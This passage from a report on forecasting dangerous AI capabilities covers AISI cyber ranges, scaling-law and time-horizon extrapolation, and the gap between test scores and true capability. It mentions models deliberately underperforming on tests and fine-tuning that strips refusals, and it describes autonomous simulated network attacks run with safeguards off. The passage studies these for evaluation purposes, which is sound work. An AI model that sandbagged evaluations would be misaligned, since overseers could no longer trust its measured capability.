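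Ten runs could also miss rare successes by the earlier model. A model that finishes once in a hundred attempts will fail ten times in a row about 90% of the time. A full-length run with Opus 4.6 cost roughly $85, so a hundred runs would have cost about $8,500, which is not much for a criminal group. Models were still making progress when they reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so their scores measure only what they did within that limit.

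A count of completed steps doesn't show why a model stopped. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then fell behind. AISI notes that such a stall could mean that the model lacked the skill for a particular step, or that it couldn't sustain a long plan. The cause affects how close the model is to the threshold. If only one skill is missing, the next model might have it or a better tool might supply it, and the remaining steps might then be easy.

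Something like this seems to have happened on AISI's other range at the time, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial control systems. In April, Mythos Preview couldn't finish it. The model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so we can't infer much from its failure about its ability to attack industrial equipment. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 runs and "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10.

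The milestone method would have let AISI test the industrial stages separately by starting the model there. It is better than a full run in that respect, because a model that fails early in a full run provides no evidence of how it would perform on later stages. The advantage of a full run is that the model reaches each stage through its own work, in whatever state that work has left it.

### "Zero Energy"

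"The Last Ones" was an easy target in several ways. AISI had planted weaknesses in the network. No defenders were watching, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms, so the range was close to the case in which failures have few consequences. AISI therefore said in April that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack a well-defended system.

To find out, AISI built harder ranges in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, "Zero Energy", took five months to design, build and secure. AISI made it with the security firm SpecterOps, gave it stronger security controls and did not deliberately leave a way in.

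AISI published the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while both Astra models solved the range in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, excluding unfinished runs, and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. One GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show the models' capabilities, not what a member of the public could get them to do.

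GPT-6.2 Astra would thus be expected to need about one attempt to succeed. Constantin reports that AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which OpenAI had reached with the help of other tests.

### How much warning the scores gave

Average step counts on "The Last Ones" rose quickly with each new Claude model. They gave anyone following them good reason to expect that some model would finish it, so they worked as a warning to prepare.

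Step counts were much less useful for predicting when a model would complete the whole task. Steps are not equal units, so a developer can't plan as though a model at step 16 of 32 were halfway there. Success on long chains is also very sensitive to small improvements, as Højmark and colleagues observe of multi-step tasks in general. If a model had to pass 32 steps without a failure, it would finish 3% of the time with a 90% success rate per step, 19% of the time at 95%, and more than half the time at 98%. A test of any one step would show only a modest gain. Models on a real range can retry and recover, so this calculation exaggerates the effect, but it helps explain how a task can go from almost impossible to routine within a few models.

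"Zero Energy" gave less warning still. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the range, so a developer who knew only its completion rate could not have told how far below the required level it was. The next models to be tested passed every time. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the range's builders had expected it to hold for a lot longer.

Step counts from an easier range probably could not have predicted the result with any confidence, because the harder range seems to have required a different ability. Progress on "The Last Ones" showed how well a model could follow a path of planted weaknesses. On "Zero Energy", the Astra models had to find a path themselves. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its ranges before. Partial credit measures progress on one task, and a harder task may require different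 abilities.

Partial credit also becomes harder to define as ranges become more realistic. When evaluators build an attack route into the range, they know its steps in advance and can count them. Without a planned route, they can still record gains such as control of another machine, but they can't be sure which gains lead toward the goal. Højmark and colleagues found the same problem with milestones.

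### Where stopping early helps

Partial tests let evaluators stop before anything dangerous happens. This works best when each stage is harmless alone and only the finished product could cause harm. The eight-week laboratory trial with novices was a test of this kind, since its final step could not produce a dangerous virus.

The milestone method has a drawback for weapons tasks, because someone must complete the first two stages before a model can start at the third. If a human writes the solution to those stages of a dangerous task, the evaluator has produced part of the hazard in order to measure the rest. Expert best-of-N carries a similar risk, because an expert who steers the model past every obstacle may lead it to a dangerous result it would not have reached alone.

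In cybersecurity, the final stage of a simulated attack can be quite safe. Taking over the whole simulated network in "The Last Ones" hurts nobody, because the network belongs to the evaluators and holds nothing of value. Evaluators can therefore let the model finish the attack, and a full success is much better evidence of its capability than a partial score.

When the threshold concerns new exploits for real software, as one of the two routes to OpenAI's Critical threshold does, an evaluator can't separate the last stage of the task from the hazard, because a working exploit is already dangerous. An evaluator who stops the model just before that point avoids the hazard but doesn't observe the capability. Even a simulated network can raise this problem if it runs real software, because a model that finds an unplanned way in might do so through a flaw that also exists in other people's systems.

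A partial score also can't show that a model has reached Critical by the other route, because the definition requires the model to complete a new kind of attack. A test on a realistic cyber range comes closest to showing this, but the evaluator then has to argue that the simulated target is as hard to attack as a real one.

Stopping a task before its final stage does not prevent harm that the model causes in earlier stages. Halting the agents one step before the solution would not have prevented the incident that the AI Security Institute disclosed in August, but cutting off internet access would have.

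## Extrapolating from compute, benchmark and time trends

Step counts on an easier cyber range did not predict how soon a model would finish a harder one. Forecasters can use more evidence by fitting a curve to the results of many earlier models and extending it to the next model. Developers need some forecast of this kind to decide how often to retest, and the EU's code calls for an estimate of when they will have a model in a higher risk tier.

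The published methods differ mainly in what they extrapolate from. A developer knows how much compute it will use to train a model and can extrapolate from that. Outsiders seldom know this, so they use scores on general benchmarks or the model's release date.

### From training compute to task success

In the main stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next fragment of text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. Loss falls quite regularly as developers use more computation. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, give a common form of the curve:

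$$L(C) = \frac{c}{C^{\gamma}} + h.$$

Here $C$ is the training compute, and the developer estimates the constants $c$, $\gamma$ and $h$ from smaller training runs. The loss approaches $h$ as compute grows but never falls below it. Since nobody sets a threshold in terms of loss, the developer needs another curve that relates loss to task success.

OpenAI published such a forecast in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Before GPT-4 had finished training, the company registered a prediction of how well it would do on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It extrapolated from models that had used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, with the curve

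$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(C)\right] = \alpha\, C^{-k},$$

where $p(C)$ is the pass rate on a problem and the average runs over a group of problems. Suppose a model passes one problem 1% of the time. Whenever added compute halves $-\log p$, the pass rate moves to its square root, so it goes from 1% to 10%, then 32%, then 56%. The underlying improvement is regular, but anyone watching the percentage would see a long flat stretch followed by a steep climb.

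OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The prediction was very accurate for the group it chose to show, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. Leaving out the hardest problems was reasonable because the method needs several smaller models with pass rates high enough to measure. But a dangerous task is usually one of the hardest problems, and a developer whose small models never complete it has no trend to extrapolate.

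A later paper, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), re-examined data from existing studies and found that downstream tasks usually had no predictable scaling law. Some scores fell before they rose, some had no trend, and some jumped. Changing the text used for training or for measuring the loss could also change the law, and a good fit in one experimental setup did not guarantee a good fit in another. The review *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a figure from Lourie and colleagues suggesting that as few as 39% of tasks may scale reliably.

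Extrapolation is more reliable when less changes between models. *Small-Scale Experiments* also cites Mayilvahanan and colleagues' finding that a model's loss corresponds to its abilities as long as the training data stay the same, even if its size and architecture change. A developer can keep the data the same within one planned series of training runs, but this is harder across generations of models, which usually differ in their data and further training. Compute is therefore most useful for forecasting the result of a training recipe that the developer has already tried at a small scale.

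### From general benchmarks to a specific ability

Ruan and colleagues used existing models rather than training new ones. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. One combination, close to an average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the top three together accounted for about 97%.

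These three numbers form a vector $S_m$, which serves as a measure of the general ability of model $m$. If $Y_m$ is the model's success rate on some more complex task, and $C_m$ is the training compute of a model in family $f$, the observational scaling law has two parts:

$$\log\frac{Y_m}{1-Y_m} \approx \beta^{\top} S_m + \alpha, \qquad S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f.$$

The left-hand equation is the logistic link between general ability and task success. Equal gains in ability add equal amounts to the log-odds of success, which produces an S-shaped curve. Adding one unit to the log-odds raises a 1% success rate to only 2.7%, but a 50% rate to 73%. The right-hand equation lets model families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability. A forecaster who already has the benchmark scores can skip this equation and therefore include models whose compute is secret, such as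 GPT-4.

Ruan and colleagues tested the method by fitting it to 47 weaker models, none trained with more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model, and predicting the results of 30 stronger ones. They also registered predictions in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the much larger Llama 3.1-405B. The predictions held up well and were much better than predictions from compute alone, probably because the same amount of compute produces different levels of ability in different model families.

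The researchers also predicted how well models would act as agents, which is closer to what evaluators need to know. They held out the best tenth of models on each of two agent benchmarks and accurately predicted their scores from those of weaker models. This is encouraging, but the evidence is thin because the held-out models were only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and GPT-4 alone on the other. The scores were also averages over many kinds of task, and such averages are easier to predict than a single ability.

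General scores can also mislead when a model is stronger in some areas than in others. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives figures from an index by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but on software engineering Astra scored 164 and Fable scored 167. A forecaster who knew only the overall scores would have wrongly picked Astra as the better programmer. These differences are small, but near a threshold small differences may determine whether a model needs stronger safeguards.

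### A forecast set against what happened

Release dates are the easiest data to get, since even secretive companies announce their models. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used them to predict the scores of the best models at a given time. They first fitted a straight line from the release date $d$ to a general measure of ability $z$, then a logistic curve from that measure to the benchmark score $y$:

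$$z = a d + b, \qquad y = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(ez+f)}}.$$

For $z$ they used Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In tests on past data from 38 models, this method had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for a curve fitted directly to release dates. Replacing Elo with a principal component like Ruan and colleagues' lowered the error slightly, to 8.2 points, but many frontier models lacked the necessary scores. Some test periods lasted only two months, so these errors provide little evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

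The researchers then forecast three agent benchmarks. Their lower forecasts assume the model has a simple set of tools, and their higher ones assume it has the best publicly known tools. The dates for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench come from the higher forecasts.

| Benchmark | January 2026, simple tools | January 2026, best tools | Expected date for a high score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
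| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.73 | no forecast | 1.0, the expert baseline, in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

On SWE-bench Verified, the best result any developer had announced by January 2026 was Anthropic's 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, six points below the forecast. With a minimal agent, the same model scored about 74%, compared with a forecast of 54% for simple tools. In April, Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, so a model passed 90% about a month later than forecast. Progress on Cybench was probably faster than forecast. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 could solve nearly all of the challenges, though with 30 attempts at each.

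This is a respectable record, especially for the date on SWE-bench. The forecasts are less useful for safety decisions, because the 95% interval for that date was almost two years wide and a developer may retest every few months. Pimpale and colleagues also warned that their forecasts might be too cautious, because they had fitted most of their curves to models from before developers began training models to reason at length, and such a change in training can shift a trend without warning.

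### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Extrapolation assumes that weaker models already show some sign of the capabilities stronger models will have. Wei and colleagues challenged this assumption in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. On some tasks they cited, such as three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words, models stayed near chance over a wide range of sizes and then improved sharply.

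Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jump often comes from how answers are scored. If an answer counts only when every part is right, small gains on each part multiply, as they do over the 32 steps of "The Last Ones". An evaluator who gave credit for each correct part would see gradual improvement throughout.

Ruan and colleagues offer another explanation that doesn't require changing the score. Early studies often had about five models spread over many orders of magnitude of compute, and with so few points a steep but smooth curve looks like a step. With many more models, four of the tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent followed smooth S-shaped curves. Ruan and colleagues could often predict where the steep part would begin from models that did only slightly better than chance. For the arithmetic tasks,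 they first had to restrict the fit to even weaker models, because many of the models in the original fit were already near-perfect, which would have made the prediction trivial.

Neither explanation accounts for every jump. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites further studies to argue that careful scoring can reduce the irregularity but not eliminate it. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* also lists breakthroughs among the common patterns.

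The dispute has limited bearing on monitoring a capability threshold, because both sides accept that the score for complete success can rise from almost nothing to a high value over a modest increase in scale. Many dangerous tasks require complete success, since an attack that fails at one essential step fails altogether. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument therefore gives no reason to expect danger to increase gradually, but it does suggest that a finer score might show improvement earlier. Such a score would be useful if it tracked the final outcome, which partial credit on the cyber ranges did only to a limited extent.

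### Two fast rises

OpenAI's models scored 27% on capture-the-flag exercises in August 2025 and 76% in November, a rise of about 2.1 units on the log-odds scale. A model that started at 5% and improved by the same amount would have reached only 31%. The rise looks dramatic partly because the models were in the steep middle of the logistic curve, where a given improvement adds the most percentage points. It was still a lot of progress for three months. Two scores can't show whether the pace would last, particularly as the second came from a version of the model specialised for coding.

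ARC-AGI-3 scores are harder to fit to any trend. The benchmark is a set of small interactive games whose rules players must discover without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1%, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By September, OpenAI was reporting a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) reports that in November, ARC Prize verified scores for GPT-6.2 Astra of 70.3% on its standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models.

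Even on the standard setup, scores rose by at least 5.4 log-odds units in eight months. A forecaster in March could not have estimated this rise from the ARC-AGI-3 scores, because the slope of a logistic curve can't be measured when every model scores close to zero. Other benchmarks might have helped if anyone had known how they related to ARC-AGI-3.

### Measuring progress by the length of tasks

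METR's time horizon measures models by task length, which has no fixed upper limit, whereas percentage scores bunch up near zero and near 100. Task length here means the time a human expert needs, so a model with a two-hour horizon at a 50% success rate may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. For some tasks it has to rely on experts' estimates instead. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results. If $t$ is the length of a task and $H$ is the model's horizon, the probability of success is

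$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 H - \log_2 t)}},$$

which equals one half when $t = H$. The slope $\beta$ shows how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR also reads off the 80% horizon, which is shorter.

A 50% horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time on average, but its success rate can vary widely between tasks of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An attacker with a task in the reliable third would have much better than 50% odds.

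To forecast, METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates and fits an exponential trend,

$$H(d) = H_0\, 2^{(d-d_0)/\tau},$$

where $H_0$ is the horizon at date $d_0$ and $\tau$ is the doubling time. The method needs human times for every task, which makes it expensive, but only one horizon and one date per model. METR compared this trend with linear and hyperbolic ones in March 2025 and found that the exponential fitted much better. It sees no sign of the slowdown that an S-shaped curve would require.

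The doubling time depends strongly on the period chosen. With the larger set of tasks that METR introduced in January 2026, the trend over all models since 2019 had a doubling time of 196 days, almost the same as with the old set. For models since 2024, it was 89 days, compared with 109 with the old set. Horizons grow by a factor of about 3.6 in a year at 196 days per doubling, and by a factor of about 17 at 89 days. A forecaster therefore has to decide whether the recent pace will last before using the trend to predict much about the next year.

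Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes how that decision affected one forecast. On 14 January, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The prediction was slightly above the long-run trend, to allow for the chance that progress had sped up. In February METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra, who by then worked at METR, judged the forecast much too conservative.

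METR published its latest estimates on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), using a task set that includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, Astra reached Cotra's 80th percentile in September, although the change in tasks makes the comparison inexact.

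### Why the intervals widen

METR's time-horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 19 software tasks in the nearly saturated set took longer than eight hours, and there were so few failures among the long tasks that the data could rule out a short horizon much better than a long one. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein as writing, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". METR later added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that task set.

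The upper end of the interval, 66 hours, is about 12 times the lower end, 5.3 hours. That is a difference of 3.6 doublings, or nearly 11 months of progress at the pace since 2024 and nearly two years at the long-run pace. The lower end is also close to the estimate for the previous Claude model, so the test could not show with confidence that the horizon had grown much. A developer could not have learned from this measurement whether it had six months before a threshold.

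Saturation also makes the estimates sensitive to choices in the analysis. When METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model in March 2026, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less. In the same note, METR estimated that correcting errors in the human times might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

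The logistic curve can fit the data badly. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet got a horizon of 59 minutes although it succeeded on almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. The model failed every task lasting two to four hours, which lowered the whole curve. The critique objects that people were drawing large conclusions about AI progress from as few as 14 tasks.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions the assumption behind the curve that each doubling of the time a task takes a human adds the same amount of difficulty for a model. Fithian refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks with a flexible curve in place of the straight line. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5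 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth in horizons as models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range came from the way the scale is built more than from improvement in the models.

Estimates of the doubling time are more robust than estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in human completion times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a plausible systematic error could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which makes sense because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the trend line without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, METR may have given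 its harder tasks to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more data.

A forecast of when a model will reach a threshold needs both the slope and the starting point. A 2.3-fold difference in the starting point is 1.2 doublings, which shifts the date by a little over four months at the latest pace, even if the slope is exactly right.

### Trends in cyber ability

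AISI has tracked progress in cybersecurity, which several of the thresholds cover. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models completed its apprentice-level tasks 9% of the time in late 2023 and 50% of the time two years later. In 2025, AISI tested the first model that could complete tasks intended for experts with more than ten years of experience.

AISI also estimates time horizons for cyber tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that these horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. The revision raised the implied yearly growth from 2.8-fold to almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI said it was unclear whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

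Two models are too few to settle that, but each revision made progress look faster than the one before, so a safety buffer based on the November estimate would have been too narrow by the spring. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* notes that the February estimate is also for 80% reliability and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges, so these horizons probably understate what a patient attacker could achieve.

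### When the slope changes

A steady trend depends on the causes of progress staying roughly the same, and AI is now one of those causes. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the increase.

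If that is right, a safety buffer that would have lasted six months at the old pace lasts about three, or anywhere from two to four and a half months across the interval. The pace may also keep rising as the models improve, which a straight line on a logarithmic plot can't represent. Outsiders can do little to check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR's researchers were very uncertain how to interpret it.

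Some evidence also suggests that the trends overstate what models can do in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a lag of a year and a half at the latest pace. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict, so the lag may be growing.

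METR accepts part of this. Its tasks are self-contained and have answers a computer can check, and it has found that models do worse on messier work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but horizons of very different lengths. A doubling time may therefore carry over from one kind of work to another even when the horizon does not.

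Naam's gap applies more to some capability thresholds than to others. Breaking into a computer system resembles METR's tasks in that the attacker can tell at once whether an attempt has worked and try again if it hasn't. Running a research programme depends much more on judgement about what to try and whether a result means anything. The benchmark trend is therefore probably a better guide to the cyber thresholds than to those for automated AI research, and it has little bearing on whether a novice could carry out a model's instructions in a laboratory.

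## How far test results understate a model's capability

Forecasts of dangerous capability start from test scores, and a score depends partly on how hard the testers tried. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test drew out of a model and what a determined user could draw out. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* reports that GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the vulnerabilities of one common type in a software vulnerability benchmark. A later project, Naptime, gave the same model a better scaffold, the software that supplies a model with tools and structures its work. The model then exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

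A model may score below its actual capability because it refuses to answer, runs out of computing time, has had no training for the task or deliberately underperforms. Even a thorough test can become outdated, because people keep finding ways to improve a finished model. Published measurements suggest that the size of the gap between score and capability depends heavily on its cause and on the kind of task.

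### Refusals, prompts and tools

A model that refuses every question on a test scores zero, whatever it knows. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download and modify. On long-form questions about biological threats, the version meant for release scored zero because it always refused, while human experts scored about 20%. After further training removed the refusals and added biology skills, the model beat the experts. The original model never refused on the cybersecurity tests, so refusals did not lower its scores there.

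METR (2024) measured the effect of training, prompts and tools on versions of GPT-4, using 195 tasks such as programming, repairing servers and answering difficult questions. In a simple agent, the raw model succeeded 5% of the time, and the June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, succeeded 30% of the time. METR then improved the prompts and tools. It also had the model propose eight actions at each step, and a second model, trained on human ratings, chose among them. The success rate rose to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

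METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has trained it competently to act as an agent. The evidence is thin because METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, and few of the tasks tested dangerous skills, where developers may have left more room for improvement. But METR had partly chosen tasks that agents of the time could sometimes do, which probably exaggerated the differences. Two well-known open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's simple agent when using the same model, so a tester can also accidentally widen the gap between test results and the model's capability.

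### Gains measured in training compute

Ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a programming test may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted the gains from different enhancements into training compute. Suppose a model trained with compute $C$ reaches a certain score with an enhancement, and a model without the enhancement would need compute $C'$ to reach the same score. The compute-equivalent gain is

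$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

Toolformer, a fairly small model trained to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute. On those tests, learning to use tools therefore helped as much as increasing the model's training compute more than 20-fold would have. Most of the enhancements in the survey were equivalent to increasing training compute more than fivefold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so many people who could never afford to train such a model could afford to improve one. Some of the enhancements made the model much more expensive to run, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more.

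A fivefold gain would have used up most of the sixfold buffer that Anthropic aimed for in 2023. Davidson and colleagues argue that developers should leave a buffer for future enhancements, for instance by lowering the success rate that counts as a pass. In 2023, Anthropic similarly counted a task as passed if the model succeeded on 10% of attempts, and considered the evaluation threshold met if the model passed half the tasks.

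The individual estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and took their data from the papers that introduced the enhancements, whose authors had reason to choose flattering tests. An estimate can also be large because extra training compute hardly improves results on a particular test. One estimate for mathematics was 1.2 million, and they acknowledge that some of their figures seem implausibly high. Many enhancements help with only one kind of task, as a calculator does with arithmetic. Developers have since built step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their models, so the 2023 figures are a poor guide to how much a user could add today.

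### Computing time

A model may fail a task only because it reached the limit on how much text it could read and write. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at AISI measured this effect in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They set the limit much higher than usual, summarised earlier work when it no longer fitted in the model's memory, and let each model submit many answers. Six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, attempted each task in five benchmarks ten times. In half of the runs, the researchers told the model whether each submission was correct.

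| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
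| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little, probably because their usual budgets were already large. That can't explain the HealthBench result, where a budget more than 600 times as large made almost no difference. Results on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, which the averages don't show, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems.

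McFadyen and colleagues also analysed AISI's cyber tests, using a partly different set of models. All ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens on capture-the-flag exercises, as were three of five at 100 million tokens on "The Last Ones". If $y(B)$ is the score in percentage points at the limit $B$, they measured the remaining growth as

$$g = \frac{y(B)-y(B/2)}{\log_{10} 2},$$

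and treated anything below one point per tenfold increase in tokens as a plateau. Since $\log_{10} 2$ is about 0.3, a model counts as still improving if the last doubling of its budget added just 0.3 points. On 71 exercises with five runs each, two extra successes would be enough. The result shows that the tests had not found the models' limits, but it doesn't show how far away those limits were.

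Newer models generally made better use of large budgets, solving harder tasks and, on most benchmarks, succeeding more consistently. A small fixed budget can therefore understate a new model's capability by more than it understated the last one's, which makes progress look slower than it is. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models over the same wide range of budgets. Results at small budgets show what an attacker with little money could do, while results at large budgets are more relevant to a well-funded one.

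On some tasks, models also score higher when they can check their work. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when it wasn't. The difference was much smaller on SWE-Bench Pro and not statistically significant on the other three benchmarks. An attacker who can run code to see whether it works gets this feedback automatically, while someone following laboratory instructions may have to do the experiment first. The scores without feedback may also be too high, because a run counted as successful if any of its submissions was right, and a real user might not know which one to trust.

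### Worst-case fine-tuning

A developer that releases a model's weights can't withdraw them or stop people from training the model further. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI therefore tried to make it as dangerous as a capable attacker could. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but unable to build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's most effective reinforcement learning methods to train one version for biology and another for cybersecurity.

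In biology, scores rose substantially on many tests. Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and using a web browser. The fine-tuned model beat OpenAI's o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and scored lower on the other three. It also remained below the expert baseline at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for that task.

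In cybersecurity, the extra training raised scores on professional-level capture-the-flag exercises only slightly, within the margin of error, and the model solved none of the simulated networks without hints. It failed mostly because its general skills were weak. For example, it managed time badly or abandoned promising approaches. Other techniques added at most four percentage points.

Wallace and colleagues also considered an attacker who keeps trying. They extended a fitted curve to estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional exercise to solve 75% of them at least once. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to go unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

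OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High threshold in either area. This is better evidence than a test of the released model would have been, because OpenAI had tried seriously to show that the model could reach the threshold. The small gains in cybersecurity also fit METR's earlier finding that a competently trained agent is hard to improve dramatically.

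However, the study didn't find the model's upper limit. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they had limited training data and used simple scaffolds, and that more elaborate scaffolds had improved performance in other studies. Their main comparison was with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its High capability threshold. They tested o3 without the same specialised training, so if OpenAI had underestimated o3, a gpt-oss score below o3's would be less reassuring. People who downloaded gpt-oss can also apply methods developed after August 2025.

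### What developers and evaluators do about it

OpenAI's general policy, the Preparedness Framework, has several of the same elements. OpenAI aims to estimate the full capability that the attacker in its threat model could extract. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the most capable settings and the best available scaffolds, and adds fine-tuning if it plans to release the weights. It treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use, so it also watches for better techniques and reassesses its evaluations as needed.

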